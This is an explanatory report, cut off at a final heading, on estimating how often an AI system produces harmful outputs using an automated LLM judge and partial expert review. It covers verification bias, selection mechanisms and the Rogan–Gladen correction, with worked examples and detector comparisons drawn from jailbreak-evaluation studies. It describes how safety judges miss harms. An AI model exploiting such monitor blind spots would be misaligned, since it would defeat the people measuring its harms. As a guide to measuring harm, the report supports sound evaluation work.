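# Estimating the Rate of Harmful AI Outputs from an Automated Judge and Selective Expert Review

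## The harmful-output rate, the judge and the reviewed subset

The harmful-output rate of an AI system is the share of its outputs that qualified experts would label harmful. Experts are slow and expensive, so a developer with thousands or millions of outputs usually relies mostly on an automated judge, a classifier (typically another language model) that marks each output as harmful or not. The judge makes mistakes. Experts check some of its verdicts, but the outputs they review are seldom chosen at random. The statistical problem is to estimate the true rate from the judge's fallible verdicts on all the outputs and the experts' trustworthy labels on a few of them.

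*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses this setup for language models, with a small set of outputs labeled by both an expert and the judge, and a much larger set labeled only by the judge. Survey statisticians were working on sampling problems with this structure in the 1930s, and epidemiologists have since developed many methods for them.

### What the rate is a rate of

An AI system's harmful-output rate depends on the prompts it receives and the version of the model. A model will usually produce more harmful text in response to prompts that testers wrote to elicit it than in response to requests for recipes, and the next version may behave differently on both. A usable definition of the rate therefore specifies the prompts, the model version and the period.

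It also has to specify whether the target is a closed set of outputs or the process that produced them. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) takes the closed-set view of a medical version of the problem, in which the group of patients and the number of cases in it are fixed, though not all the cases have been counted. *Boundedly Bad Judges* instead defines the failure rate as an expected value, an average over the prompts the model might receive. If experts review every output, the rate for the closed set is known exactly, but the rate for the process remains somewhat uncertain because those outputs are only a sample of what it could produce. This report uses the simpler closed-set view, so the harmful rate here means the share of harmful outputs in one fixed log.

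The harmful-output rate can also be measured by counting exposures instead of outputs. Facebook defines prevalence as the share of all content views in which the content broke the rules, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one view. If one post in a hundred is harmful and it draws ten times as many views as each of the others, harmful content accounts for 1% of posts but about 9% of views. The two counts give nearly the same rate for a chatbot whose answers mostly reach one reader each. From here on, each output counts once.

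### Scoring the judge

The expert label is a qualified reviewer's decision on whether an output is harmful. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) holds that expert ratings remain the standard for assessing a language model's ratings in safety assessment, where judgments depend partly on values. Experts make mistakes and disagree with one another, which complicates the estimation, but most of the methods start by assuming that their labels are correct.

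If every output had both a verdict and an expert label, each would fall into one of four cells.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | *a* (correct alarms) | *b* (false alarms) |
| Unflagged | *c* (misses) | *d* (correct passes) |

The harmful rate is (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*). Four other quantities describe how well the judge does:

- **Sensitivity**, *a* / (*a* + *c*), is the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge flags.
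- **Specificity**, *d* / (*b* + *d*), is the share of truly harmless outputs that the judge leaves unflagged.
- **Precision**, *a* / (*a* + *b*), is the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful. Epidemiologists call it the positive predictive value.
- **The missed-harm rate**, *c* / (*c* + *d*), is the share of unflagged outputs that are truly harmful. Its name in epidemiology is the false omission rate.

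Precision and the missed-harm rate divide by row totals, the numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs, which are known because the judge has given a verdict on every output. Sensitivity and specificity divide by column totals, the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, which are unknown until experts have labelled the whole log, and labelling the whole log would make estimation unnecessary.

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) gives enough figures to fill in the table for a real LLM judge. Human annotators and the judge labelled the same 900 randomly sampled outputs, 100 from each of nine models. If the label "N/A" counts as not hateful, the figures work out to 215 correct alarms, 59 false alarms, 19 misses and 607 correct passes. The judge's sensitivity is then 92%, its specificity 91%, its precision 78% and its missed-harm rate 3%.

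These numbers are respectable for material of which 26% was hateful, but precision depends heavily on how common the harm is. If a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity classified 10,000 outputs, of which only 100 were harmful, it would flag about 92 of the harmful outputs and about 877 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its precision would drop below 10%.

### Two-phase sampling

Two-phase sampling, or double sampling, takes a cheap measurement on everyone and an expensive one on a chosen subset. Lumley and Chen (2022), in *Choosing good subsamples for regression modelling*, trace the idea back at least to a 1938 paper by Jerzy Neyman. Psychiatric surveys are a typical use. *Help-Seeking Behaviors and Related Factors in Chinese Patients With Major Depressive Disorder* describes a survey in Tianjin, China, in which researchers screened 11,748 adults with a short questionnaire. For a full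 diagnostic interview, they then selected everyone at high risk of a mental disorder, 45.7% of those at medium risk and 11.5% of those at low risk. These unequal fractions concentrated the interviews on likely cases, and a surveyor who knows the fractions can correct for the imbalance. In epidemiology, *Design and analysis issues in gene and environment studies* credits White with proposing the two-stage design in 1982. It suits studies in which both the disease and its suspected cause are rare.

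The AI problem most closely resembles chart review in medicine. Hospital databases hold diagnosis codes, procedures and prescriptions, which an algorithm can search to find, for example, patients whose cancer has returned. The codes are unreliable, so trained reviewers read some patients' full notes, or charts, and decide what happened. This takes time and money. In *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* (Lotspeich, Kedar and colleagues, 2025), four auditors spent six months on the charts of 100 out of 1,000 patients. *Optimal Multi-Wave Validation of Secondary Use Data with Outcome and Exposure Misclassification* (2021) puts the cost of checking around 4,000 patients' records at another clinic at over US$60,000 a year. The AI problem has the same structure, with outputs in place of patients and a judge in place of the algorithm.

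Tang and colleagues studied a hospital cohort in which reviewers had read all 3,336 charts, a rare level of coverage that makes it possible to see what a partial review could have missed. Among the 2,503 breast cancer patients whose charts established whether the cancer had returned within three years, 108 had a recurrence. The published accuracy figures imply that the algorithm flagged 136 patients and was right about 68. The other 40 recurrences were among the 2,367 patients it did not flag. Those 40 patients were only 1.7% of the unflagged group but 37% of all recurrences. When the unflagged group is this large, even a small error rate within it can leave out a substantial share of the cases the investigator is trying to count. Investigators nonetheless often read every flagged chart and few or none of the others, because a reviewer may have to read a great many unflagged charts to find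 one case.

Yang, Shepherd and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Two-Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators With Multiple Parameters* that machine-learning researchers have recently developed similar ideas in their own field. One is prediction-powered inference, which corrects a model's average prediction using the errors found in a labelled sample.

### Ten thousand outputs and six hundred labels

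In a fictional example, a developer has logged 10,000 outputs from one version of its model. The judge flagged 800 outputs and left 9,200 unflagged. Experts reviewed 400 of the flagged outputs and found 240 harmful. They also reviewed 200 of the unflagged outputs and found 4 harmful.

| | Outputs | Reviewed | Harmful | Harmless | Never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 400 | 240 | 160 | 400 |
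| Unflagged | 9,200 | 200 | 4 | 196 | 9,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | 244 | 356 | 9,400 |

What is the harmful rate? Two answers are easy to compute, and neither is safe to use.

The flagged rate is the easier of the two, at 800 out of 10,000, or 8.0%. It counts *a* + *b*, while the harmful rate counts *a* + *c*, so the two rates are equal only if there are as many false alarms (*b*) as misses (*c*). The experts found 160 false alarms and 4 misses among the outputs they read, so the developer knows that its judge makes both kinds of error. It does not know which kind is more common in the whole log, because the experts have not read 9,000 of the unflagged outputs, and some of those could be misses.

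The flagged rate can be far from the true rate. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, give the example of a disease that 10% of people have and a test with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. Out of 100 people, the test correctly identifies 7 of the 10 who are ill and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 who are well, so the observed rate is 16%. If 25% of people were ill, the observed rate would be exactly 25% because the misses and false alarms would cancel, though many individual diagnoses would still be wrong. The flagged rate is least accurate when harms are rare. For example, the hate-speech judge above would flag 9.7% of the outputs in a log where 1% were harmful.

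Collecting more outputs does not correct the bias in the flagged rate. A rate calculated from ten million outputs would have a tiny margin of error around the wrong number. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise criticizes evaluations that use a language model as the judge, because the raw judged rate is generally biased and evaluators typically publish it without even a confidence interval.

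The harmful-output rate among the outputs the experts reviewed is also not a reliable estimate of the rate in the full log, even if every expert label is correct. The experts found 244 harmful outputs among the 600 they read, which is 40.7%. But they read half of the flagged outputs and only about one in 46 of the unflagged ones, so flagged outputs make up two thirds of the reviewed set, compared with 8% of the 10,000 outputs in the log.

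The share of reviewed outputs that experts find harmful depends on how many flagged and unflagged outputs they read. If they still reviewed 600 outputs, and still found harm in 60% of the flagged ones and 2% of the unflagged ones, an even split of 300 and 300 would yield 186 harmful outputs, or 31.0%. Reviewing 100 flagged and 500 unflagged outputs would yield 70, or 11.7%. The share varies from 12% to 41% with the allocation of reviews, while the model, its outputs and the judge stay the same, so it cannot be the harmful rate. Computing the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the reviewed outputs alone distorts them in the same way, which epidemiologists call verification bias.

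The right answer depends on how the developer chose those 600 outputs, which the table doesn't show. If the developer drew the 400 at random from the flagged outputs and the 200 at random from the unflagged ones, then the 2% that experts found harmful among the unflagged outputs is a fair estimate for the 9,000 they never read, though an imprecise one because it rests on only 4 harmful outputs. If the 200 were instead outputs that users had complained about, they were presumably worse than most, and 2% would be too high, perhaps by a lot. The estimate would be too low if reviewers had skipped long conversations because of the reading time, and harm tended to appear late in long conversations. Each percentage point of error here changes the estimate by 90 harmful outputs, or 0.9 points on the harmful rate, which is a lot for a rate that might be in single digits.

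The same table could also arise without sampling the log. An engineer testing the judge might gather 244 outputs already known to be harmful and 356 known to be harmless, then count how many of each the judge flags. The engineer's choice of those numbers would fix the 40.7% before the test began and partly determine the 60% and the 2%. The test could still show how often the judge errs on harmful outputs and how often on harmless ones, provided the engineer's examples resemble those in the log.

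## Finding out how outputs were chosen for review

The developer needs to find out how the 600 outputs were chosen for expert review before correcting anything. Every correction applies some figure measured on those 600 to the 9,400 outputs nobody read, and how the 600 were chosen determines which figures hold for the rest. A correction that uses a figure that doesn't hold gives a wrong answer no matter how many labels the experts supply.

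Statisticians treat the absent expert labels as missing data. *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (Chen, McCormick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard terms, which go back to a 1976 paper by Rubin. Labels are missing completely at random if the chance that a label is missing depends on nothing about the case. They are missing at random if that chance depends only on things the investigator has observed, and missing not at random if it depends on the missing values themselves. The name "missing at random" is misleading because it also covers deliberate selection. For example, a team that reads every flagged output and a random sample of one in fifty of the others meets the definition.

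For judged outputs, it helps to split the last category in two, because only one of its two kinds of dependence on the truth is fairly easy to correct.

| Selection | Review depends on | Missing-data term | What also holds for unreviewed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing about the output | Missing completely at random | Everything, including the harmful share |
| Recorded | The verdict and other logged features | Missing at random | The chance of harm, given the verdict and those features |
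| Label-based | The true label | Missing not at random | The chance of a flag, given the true label |
| Hidden | Harmfulness, in ways nobody logged | Missing not at random | Neither of those chances |

### Four routes to an expert

Random selection gives every output in the log the same chance of review. The harmful share among the reviewed outputs is then an unbiased estimate of the harmful rate, as Liu notes in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) for YouTube videos that break the site's rules. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and similar work need some such link between labelled and unlabelled outputs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explicitly assumes that outputs are chosen for human labelling independently and at random, regardless of the judge's verdict or whether the output is actually harmful. Random selection is inefficient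 when flags and harms are rare. A random sample of 600 from the example log would include only about 48 flagged outputs.

Most teams prefer to have experts review the outputs that are likely to be harmful, and they use the judge to find them. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), GPT-5.4 judges each response eight times, and the share of "safe" votes helps determine which responses go to a human. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system that Pinterest runs every day. An item's chance of being sampled rises with its views and its risk score from existing safety models. A language model labels the sampled items, and people check a random subsample of its labels.

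Both are cases of recorded selection. Among outputs with the same verdict and the same logged features, the reviewed ones are no more and no less harmful than the rest:

P(harmful | verdict, features, reviewed) = P(harmful | verdict, features)

Any features used to choose outputs for review matter as much as the judge's verdict. Suppose that 200 of the 800 flagged outputs in the example concern medicine, and that experts review all of those and a random 200 of the other 600. They find 160 harmful medical outputs and 80 harmful ones on other topics. That is 240 out of 400, as in the example table, so the precision looks like 60%. But only 40% of the 600 non-medical outputs are harmful, so the 800 flagged outputs contain 160 + 240 = 400 harmful ones, and the true precision is 50%. A developer can work this out if it logged the topic, but otherwise the selection is hidden. Similarly, *Verification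 problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that a medical test's predictive values stay unbiased if only the test result decided who got the definitive examination, but not if doctors also used other information about the patient.

Label-based selection runs the other way, as with the engineer who tests the judge on known harmful and known harmless examples. Builders of benchmarks for judges often do this. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, assembled 534 labelled entries and kept the numbers of desirable and undesirable ones similar. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) pairs each harmful prompt with four harmful responses, which people checked, and with other responses chosen for being safe, irrelevant or useless. Neither the harmful share in such a set nor the judge's precision on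 it carries over to the log, but the chance of a flag given the truth does:

P(flagged | true label, reviewed) = P(flagged | true label)

*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) shows why this is enough to recover the overall rate, using an example about job candidates. Every candidate's work experience is on file, but some withhold their income, and whether they do so depends on the income itself. Among both high and low earners, those who disclose their income are as likely to be experienced as those who don't. An investigator can therefore use the candidates who disclose to measure the share of experienced candidates in each income group, combine this with the share in the whole file, and solve two equations for the share of high earners. This works as long as high and low earners differ in experience. Correcting a flagged rate with sensitivity and specificity follows the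 same logic, with the verdict in place of experience and harm in place of income.

The collected examples must resemble the outputs in the log, and this condition is easy to break. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, warns that studies which recruit sick and healthy people separately tend to pick clear-cut cases of both, a problem known as spectrum bias. Similarly, a judge tested on blatant bomb recipes and harmless cake recipes will look better than it is. Archives of past incidents create a less obvious problem. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) observes that selective human supervision tends to yield reliable positive examples and leave most outputs unlabelled. An archive of confirmed harms can't measure the judge's sensitivity if the developer found those harms by following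 up the judge's own flags, because the archive then contains no harms that the judge missed and the judge will score 100% on it.

That archive is already close to hidden selection, in which something related to harm influenced which outputs were reviewed but left no usable record. User complaints are the most familiar source. Dobi and colleagues point out that people under-report many harms, that some users do not report content they went looking for, and that measured prevalence at Pinterest correlates only weakly with confirmed reports. Choosing outputs for review because of complaints inflates the estimated missed-harm rate, as in the earlier example of the 200 unflagged outputs. It also inflates estimated sensitivity if users complain mostly about blatant harms, which a judge catches more easily.

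Reviewers can introduce hidden selection even when no one has complained about an output. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that whoever assigns cases may draw on "soft information", such as interviews, free text or unlogged history, that bears on the outcome. De Groot and colleagues describe a prostate cancer study in which 145 of 1,000 men met the criterion for a biopsy, but 54 of them never had one, for unknown reasons. Nobody can tell from the study whether those 54 men differed from the other 91.

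### Two meanings of "outcome-dependent"

Researchers often call a review process "outcome-dependent" but disagree on which outcome they mean. Hait (2026), in *Orthogonal Validation-Augmented Cox Regression with Internally Validated Failure Indicators*, studies patient records in which experts have confirmed only some of the recorded events. Hait uses "outcome-dependent" for validation that depends on the error-prone record, with investigators sending apparent events to experts more often than apparent non-events. For an automated judge, the equivalent is selecting outputs by the judge's verdict, which is a case of recorded selection.

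Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, use the same phrase for selection that depends on the true value. They took 46,418 housing records with known prices and hid most of the prices. Expensive houses were two, five or ten times as likely as the others to keep a visible price. They then used six methods, including prediction-powered inference and a plain analysis of the labelled records, to estimate how price relates to income, night-time lighting and road length. All six gave biased estimates, and the bias generally grew as this ratio increased. This kind of selection doesn't change how likely a prediction is at a given true price, but none of the six methods is designed to use that fact.

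A developer who reads that a method "handles outcome-dependent sampling" needs to check whether "outcome" means the judge's verdict or the expert's label, because the two readings of the 600 reviews lead to very different conclusions about the judge.

### Verification bias

Take the verdict reading first. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* again be the four cell counts for the whole log. Experts review a share *r*₁ of the flagged outputs and a share *r*₀ of the unflagged ones, at random within each group. On average they will see

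- *r*₁*a* correct alarms and *r*₁*b* false alarms
- *r*₀*c* misses and *r*₀*d* correct passes.

Precision among the reviewed outputs is *r*₁*a* / (*r*₁*a* + *r*₁*b*). The *r*₁ cancels, leaving the true precision. The missed-harm rate survives in the same way because *r*₀ cancels. Sensitivity mixes the two groups, so nothing cancels. The distortion is easiest to see in odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The true odds for sensitivity are *a*/*c*, and the apparent odds are

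*r*₁*a* / *r*₀*c* = (*a*/*c*) × (*r*₁/*r*₀)

For specificity the ratio turns upside down:

*r*₀*d* / *r*₁*b* = (*d*/*b*) × (*r*₀/*r*₁)

In the example, *r*₁ is 400/800, or 50%, and *r*₀ is 200/9,200, or about 2.2%, so *r*₁/*r*₀ is exactly 23. The experts saw 240 correct alarms and 4 misses, so the apparent odds are 60 to 1. Dividing by 23 gives 2.6 to 1. The table compares the figures for the reviewed set with those for the whole log, assuming that only the verdict influenced which outputs were chosen.

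| | Among the 600 reviewed | After accounting for selection by verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Missed-harm rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Sensitivity | 98.4% | 72.3% |
| Specificity | 55.1% | 96.6% |

The judge misses more than a quarter of the harmful outputs and rarely flags harmless ones. If we calculated accuracy from the reviewed outputs alone, we would wrongly conclude that it almost never misses a harmful output and flags nearly half of the harmless ones. The figures in the right-hand column come from scaling each group's expert labels up to the size of the group, which epidemiologists call the Begg–Greenes correction.

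*An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that independently checks the formula. An algorithm searches 1,100 patient records and flags 100. Reviewers read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged charts, so *r*₁/*r*₀ is 10. They find 49 correct alarms and 3 misses, which gives an apparent sensitivity of 94.2%. Scaled up to the full cohort, the counts are 98 and 60, and the sensitivity is 62.0%. The odds fall from 49/3 to 98/60, a factor of ten, which matches *r*₁/*r*₀. These quantities are easy to confuse, and the paper itself mistakenly gives the true prevalence as 9.1%, which is the flagged share (100 out of 1,100). Its own scaled-up table has 158 cases, or 14.4%.

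Reviewing equal numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs, as in that illustration, makes *r*₁/*r*₀ equal to the number of unflagged outputs divided by the number of flagged ones. The distortion therefore grows as flags become rarer. Bhasin and colleagues likewise found in simulations that the upward bias in sensitivity grew as the disease became rarer.

*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes how leaving out unverified patients usually makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. The same bias arises whenever reviewers favour flagged outputs, and oversampling unflagged outputs would reverse it. Selecting outputs by other recorded features can also lower measured accuracy. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of attacks on language models' safeguards, two raters audited 240 responses, deliberately oversampling those on which automatic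 judges disagreed. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 (78%) of the 132 responses with a clear-cut label. Agreement across all responses was probably higher, because the sample overrepresented contested cases. According to the study, the label shares in its audit are not estimates of how often attacks succeed.

Selecting outputs for review by the judge's verdict does not change the product of the odds for sensitivity and the odds for specificity, because the factors *r*₁/*r*₀ and *r*₀/*r*₁ cancel. In the example, this product is 73.5 in both columns. It is a fair measure of how well the judge separates harmful from harmless outputs, but many different harmful rates are compatible with it.

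Medical researchers overlooked verification bias for a long time. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 that found unrecognized verification bias in 26% of them. It also cites a later review of 112 studies in major journals that found the bias in 54%.

### Every kind of output needs some chance of review

The corrections for recorded selection also require that every kind of output, as defined by the verdict and the other features used to choose outputs for review, had some chance of reaching an expert. Statisticians call this positivity or overlap. Chen and colleagues and Hait both require that this chance stay above some fixed positive minimum, which is a slightly stronger condition.

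In medicine, some test results have no chance of being checked. A surgeon can biopsy the bright spots on a scan for cancer that has spread, but has no site to biopsy if the scan shows none. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes a similar gap in prostate cancer screening, where doctors recommend a biopsy only if the level of a protein in the blood exceeds a threshold. Researchers therefore know little about how many men below the threshold have the disease.

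If the developer in the example had reviewed no unflagged outputs, its only review data would be 240 harmful outputs out of 400. The precision of 60% would still be sound, so it could infer about 480 harmful outputs among the 800 flagged. The apparent sensitivity would be 100% and the apparent specificity 0% for any judge that raises both correct and false alarms, because the reviewed set could contain neither misses nor correct passes. The data could not determine the missed-harm rate, so the harmful rate could lie anywhere from 4.8%, if every unflagged output is harmless, to 96.8%, if every one is harmful. Reviewing more flagged outputs would not narrow this range much. Nobody would believe the upper figure, but the reasons for disbelieving it would have to come from outside the log.

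Checking even a few unflagged outputs gives some information about what the detectors miss. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) uses automatic detectors to find abusive turns in conversations, and also reports a check of 29 turns that the detectors had passed. Four of them (13.8%) contained mistreatment. The 95% interval runs from 5.5% to 30.6%, but the paper describes it as only nominal because the turns came in clusters. The estimate is very rough, but it makes it hard to believe that the detectors miss almost nothing.

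The requirement applies to every feature that steered review, not only the verdict, so some outputs may have no chance of review for less obvious reasons. For example, the team may have no expert who reads Hindi, or the review tool may be unable to display conversations beyond a certain length. A rule that sends humans every output above a cutoff score and none below it excludes the low-scoring outputs by design. Pinterest's engineers add a small constant to every item's risk score so that even the safest-looking content can be selected, and they fill in missing scores so that new items can be selected too. A small chance of review satisfies the formal condition, but each expert label must then stand in for many outputs. Each reviewed unflagged output in the example stands in for 46, and it would stand in for 5,000 if the chance of review were one in 5,000.

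### Reading the logs

The best evidence of how outputs were chosen is a record made before the experts began. *MisleadQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with misleading context, has a good one. It audited 150 of 959 items, with a set number from each of five categories. It fixed the sample before annotation started and picked items with a hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled number, using the published seed 20261007. Anyone with the items and the procedure can repeat the draw and confirm that the items were not hand-picked.

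Where no such record exists, a developer can reconstruct how outputs were chosen. The most useful thing to find is each output's review probability. Pinterest stores the identity and sampling weight of every sampled item, and the versions of the model, prompt and policy behind each label. The versions matter because developers update their judges. If a developer used an old judge's verdicts to choose outputs for review, but the table contains a new judge's verdicts, the developer has to keep the old verdicts as a recorded feature, or the selection becomes hidden because it depended on them.

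It also helps to compare the outputs sent for review with those that came back reviewed. If reviewers skip the upsetting ones, the reviewed outputs are no longer a random sample, even if the 200 sent were drawn at random. The developer should label outputs that entered the queue through complaints, escalations or a colleague's hunch to record how they got there, and analyse them separately from the sampled ones.

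File order can also make a reviewed sample unrepresentative. The human audit in the mistreatment study used the first rows of each file instead of a fresh random sample. In one file, five of the seven true positives were in the first 22 rows. The authors calculated that a random order would produce such a concentration with a probability of only 0.005, and concluded that the audited rows were not representative. They could run this test because they had a count of true positives for the whole file, and could not have detected the enrichment from labels on the audited rows alone.

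Anyone estimating the rate also needs to know whether flagged and unflagged outputs received the same kind of review. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of a simple test for elbow fractures. Patients who tested positive were supposed to get an X-ray, and those who tested negative were supposed to get a follow-up phone call, but some of the negatives had an X-ray anyway. When the researchers used only the X-ray results and corrected for selection, the test's ability to rule out a fracture fell below the 97% they wanted. Skimming unflagged outputs while reading flagged ones carefully would hide misses in much the same way.

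Finally, the developer can compare reviewed with unreviewed outputs on every feature it has logged, such as topic, language, length and judge score. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting these differences along with the number of unverified cases, and Song and colleagues list standard statistics for measuring them. If the two groups differ greatly on a feature, the correction has to take that feature into account.

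### What the data can and cannot rule out

The example data rule out two of the four cases. The first is random selection, which would have led experts to review flagged and unflagged outputs at similar rates. They reviewed 50% of the flagged outputs and 2% of the unflagged ones. The second is label-based selection with representative examples. In that case, the judge would flag 98.4% of harmful outputs and 44.9% of harmless ones, so it would flag at least 44.9% of any log, but it flagged only 8% of this one. Either nobody chose the examples by their true label, or the judge was much more likely to flag the harmless examples than the harmless outputs in the log.

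No such test can show whether selection depended only on recorded information or also on something unrecorded. Imagine two logs that give the developer identical records. In both, experts found 4 harmful outputs among 200 unflagged ones. In the first log, 180 of the other 9,000 unflagged outputs are harmful, the same 2% rate as among those reviewed. In the second, reviewers avoided long conversations, nobody logged the length, and 900 of the 9,000 are harmful. If the reviewed half of the flagged outputs is typical, the judge's sensitivity is 72% in the first log and 35% in the second.

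*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* proves that the assumption that data are missing at random is testable if and only if at least two variables have missing values. Here only the expert label has missing values, so the assumption can't be tested. The reason, according to *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018), is that checking a theory of why data are missing requires the missing data. A close match between reviewed and unreviewed outputs on every logged feature is reassuring, but it is evidence only about those features. The case for recorded selection therefore has to rest on knowledge of how outputs were chosen for review. Where that knowledge is limited, a developer can still calculate how far the estimate would move under different degrees of hidden selection.

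Unlike the old labels, new ones can distinguish the two logs. If the developer draws another 200 outputs at random from the 9,000 unread ones and the experts read all 200, they should find about 4 harmful outputs in the first log and about 20 in the second.

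## Correcting the flagged rate with the judge's sensitivity and specificity

A developer who has tested the judge on outputs already known to be harmful or harmless can use the results to correct the flagged rate. The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The paper showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The estimator uses only the flagged rate, the sensitivity and the specificity.

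### Solving for the harmful rate

Every flagged output is either a correct alarm or a false alarm. Write *h* for the harmful rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. The judge flags a share Se of the harmful outputs, so correct alarms make up Se × *h* of the log. It also flags a share 1 − Sp of the harmless ones, so false alarms make up (1 − Sp) × (1 − *h*). By the law of total probability, the flagged rate *p* is the sum of the two:

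*p* = Se × *h* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *h*)

Collecting the terms in *h* gives

*p* = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × *h*

and solving for *h* gives the estimator:

*h* = (*p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the engineer runs the judge on 100 known harmful outputs and 100 known harmless ones. It flags 72 of the harmful outputs and 3 of the harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity 97%. In the developer's log of 10,000 outputs, it flagged 8%. The estimate is

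*h* = (0.08 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.72 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.69 = 7.2%

This judge would flag 3% of a log with no harmful outputs and 72% of a log with only harmful outputs, a range of 69 percentage points. A flagged rate of 8% is 5 points above the bottom of that range, so the estimated rate of harmful outputs is 5/69, or 7.2%. In a log of 10,000 outputs, that means about 725 are harmful. The judge flagged about 522 of them, along with about 278 harmless ones.

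The raw flagged rate of 8.0% was close to the true rate only because the true rate happens to be near the point where misses and false alarms cancel. For this judge, that point is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.28), or 9.7%. The flagged rate is too high when the true rate is below 9.7% and too low when it is above.

### The standard error

The estimate of 7.2% is much less certain than it looks. If the judge had flagged 2 of the 100 harmless examples instead of 3, the estimate would be 8.6%, and if it had flagged 4, the estimate would be 5.9%. One harmless example can therefore change the estimate by 1.3 points, nearly a fifth of its value. One harmful example has much less effect, since catching 71 or 73 instead of 72 would change the estimate by only about 0.1 points.

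Rogan and Gladen's variance formula accounts for all three sources of error. With *n* outputs in the log, *m*₁ known harmful examples and *m*₀ known harmless ones, it is

Var(*h*) ≈ [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *h*² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁ + (1 − *h*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The three terms in the brackets come from the flagged rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Each is the ordinary variance of a proportion, multiplied by the square of how much the estimate changes with that proportion. When harm is rare, *h*² is tiny and (1 − *h*)² is close to one, so errors in the specificity dominate.

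In the example, the standard error is 2.4 points. Uncertainty in specificity accounts for 93% of the variance, sensitivity for 4%, and the flagged rate for 3%. The flagged rate's share assumes the log is a sample from a larger process. It would be smaller for a closed log, but the standard error would still be 2.4 points. Judging a million outputs instead of 10,000 would only reduce the standard error to 2.3 points, as would testing the judge on 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100. Testing the judge on 1,000 harmless examples would reduce the standard error to about 1 point.

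*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, gives a medical example with the same weakness. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In an earlier validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given a negative result for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The correction more than halves the estimate, mostly because of one false positive among the 32 uninfected people. With a second false positive, the formula would have given a negative prevalence.

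### Youden's J

The denominator of the estimator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It is the difference between the rate at which the judge flags harmful outputs and the rate at which it flags harmless ones. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags both kinds equally often. When J is 0, the flagged rate is the same whatever the harmful rate is, so no formula can recover the harmful rate from it.

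Between those extremes, a small J magnifies every error. The formula divides by J, so an error of one point in the flagged rate becomes 1.4 points in the estimate when J is 0.69 and 5 points when J is 0.2. The variance contains the factor 1/J², so if the rest stays the same, halving J quadruples the variance and doubles the width of an interval built from it.

Real harm detectors vary a great deal in this respect. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares several of them with human labels on 1,040 responses from two Llama models under attack. People labelled 48 of the responses, or 4.6%, as successful attacks. The paper reports each detector's misses and false alarms, and the other columns below are calculated from these. The last column is the standard error of a corrected rate if the detector's sensitivity and specificity were estimated from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples.

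| Detector | Misses, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | Flagged rate | J | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% | 0.92 | 1.5 points |
| Lexical matching | 7 | 27 | 6.5% | 0.83 | 1.9 points |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% | 0.56 | 1.4 points |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% | 0.23 | 8.9 points |

Of the four judges, OpenAI Moderation has the flagged rate closest to the true rate, but only because its false alarms happened to roughly offset the 35 of 48 successful attacks it missed. Its low J of 0.23 reflects these errors. A corrected rate with a standard error of 9 points would be too imprecise to be useful for a harm that occurs 5% of the time.

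A higher J does not always mean a smaller standard error, though. The HarmBench classifier has a much lower J than Llama Guard 3 but a slightly smaller standard error, because it raises hardly any false alarms. For rare harms, a developer who plans to use this correction may do better with a judge that misses a fair number of harmful outputs than with one that flags too many harmless ones.

### The Lang–Reiczigel interval

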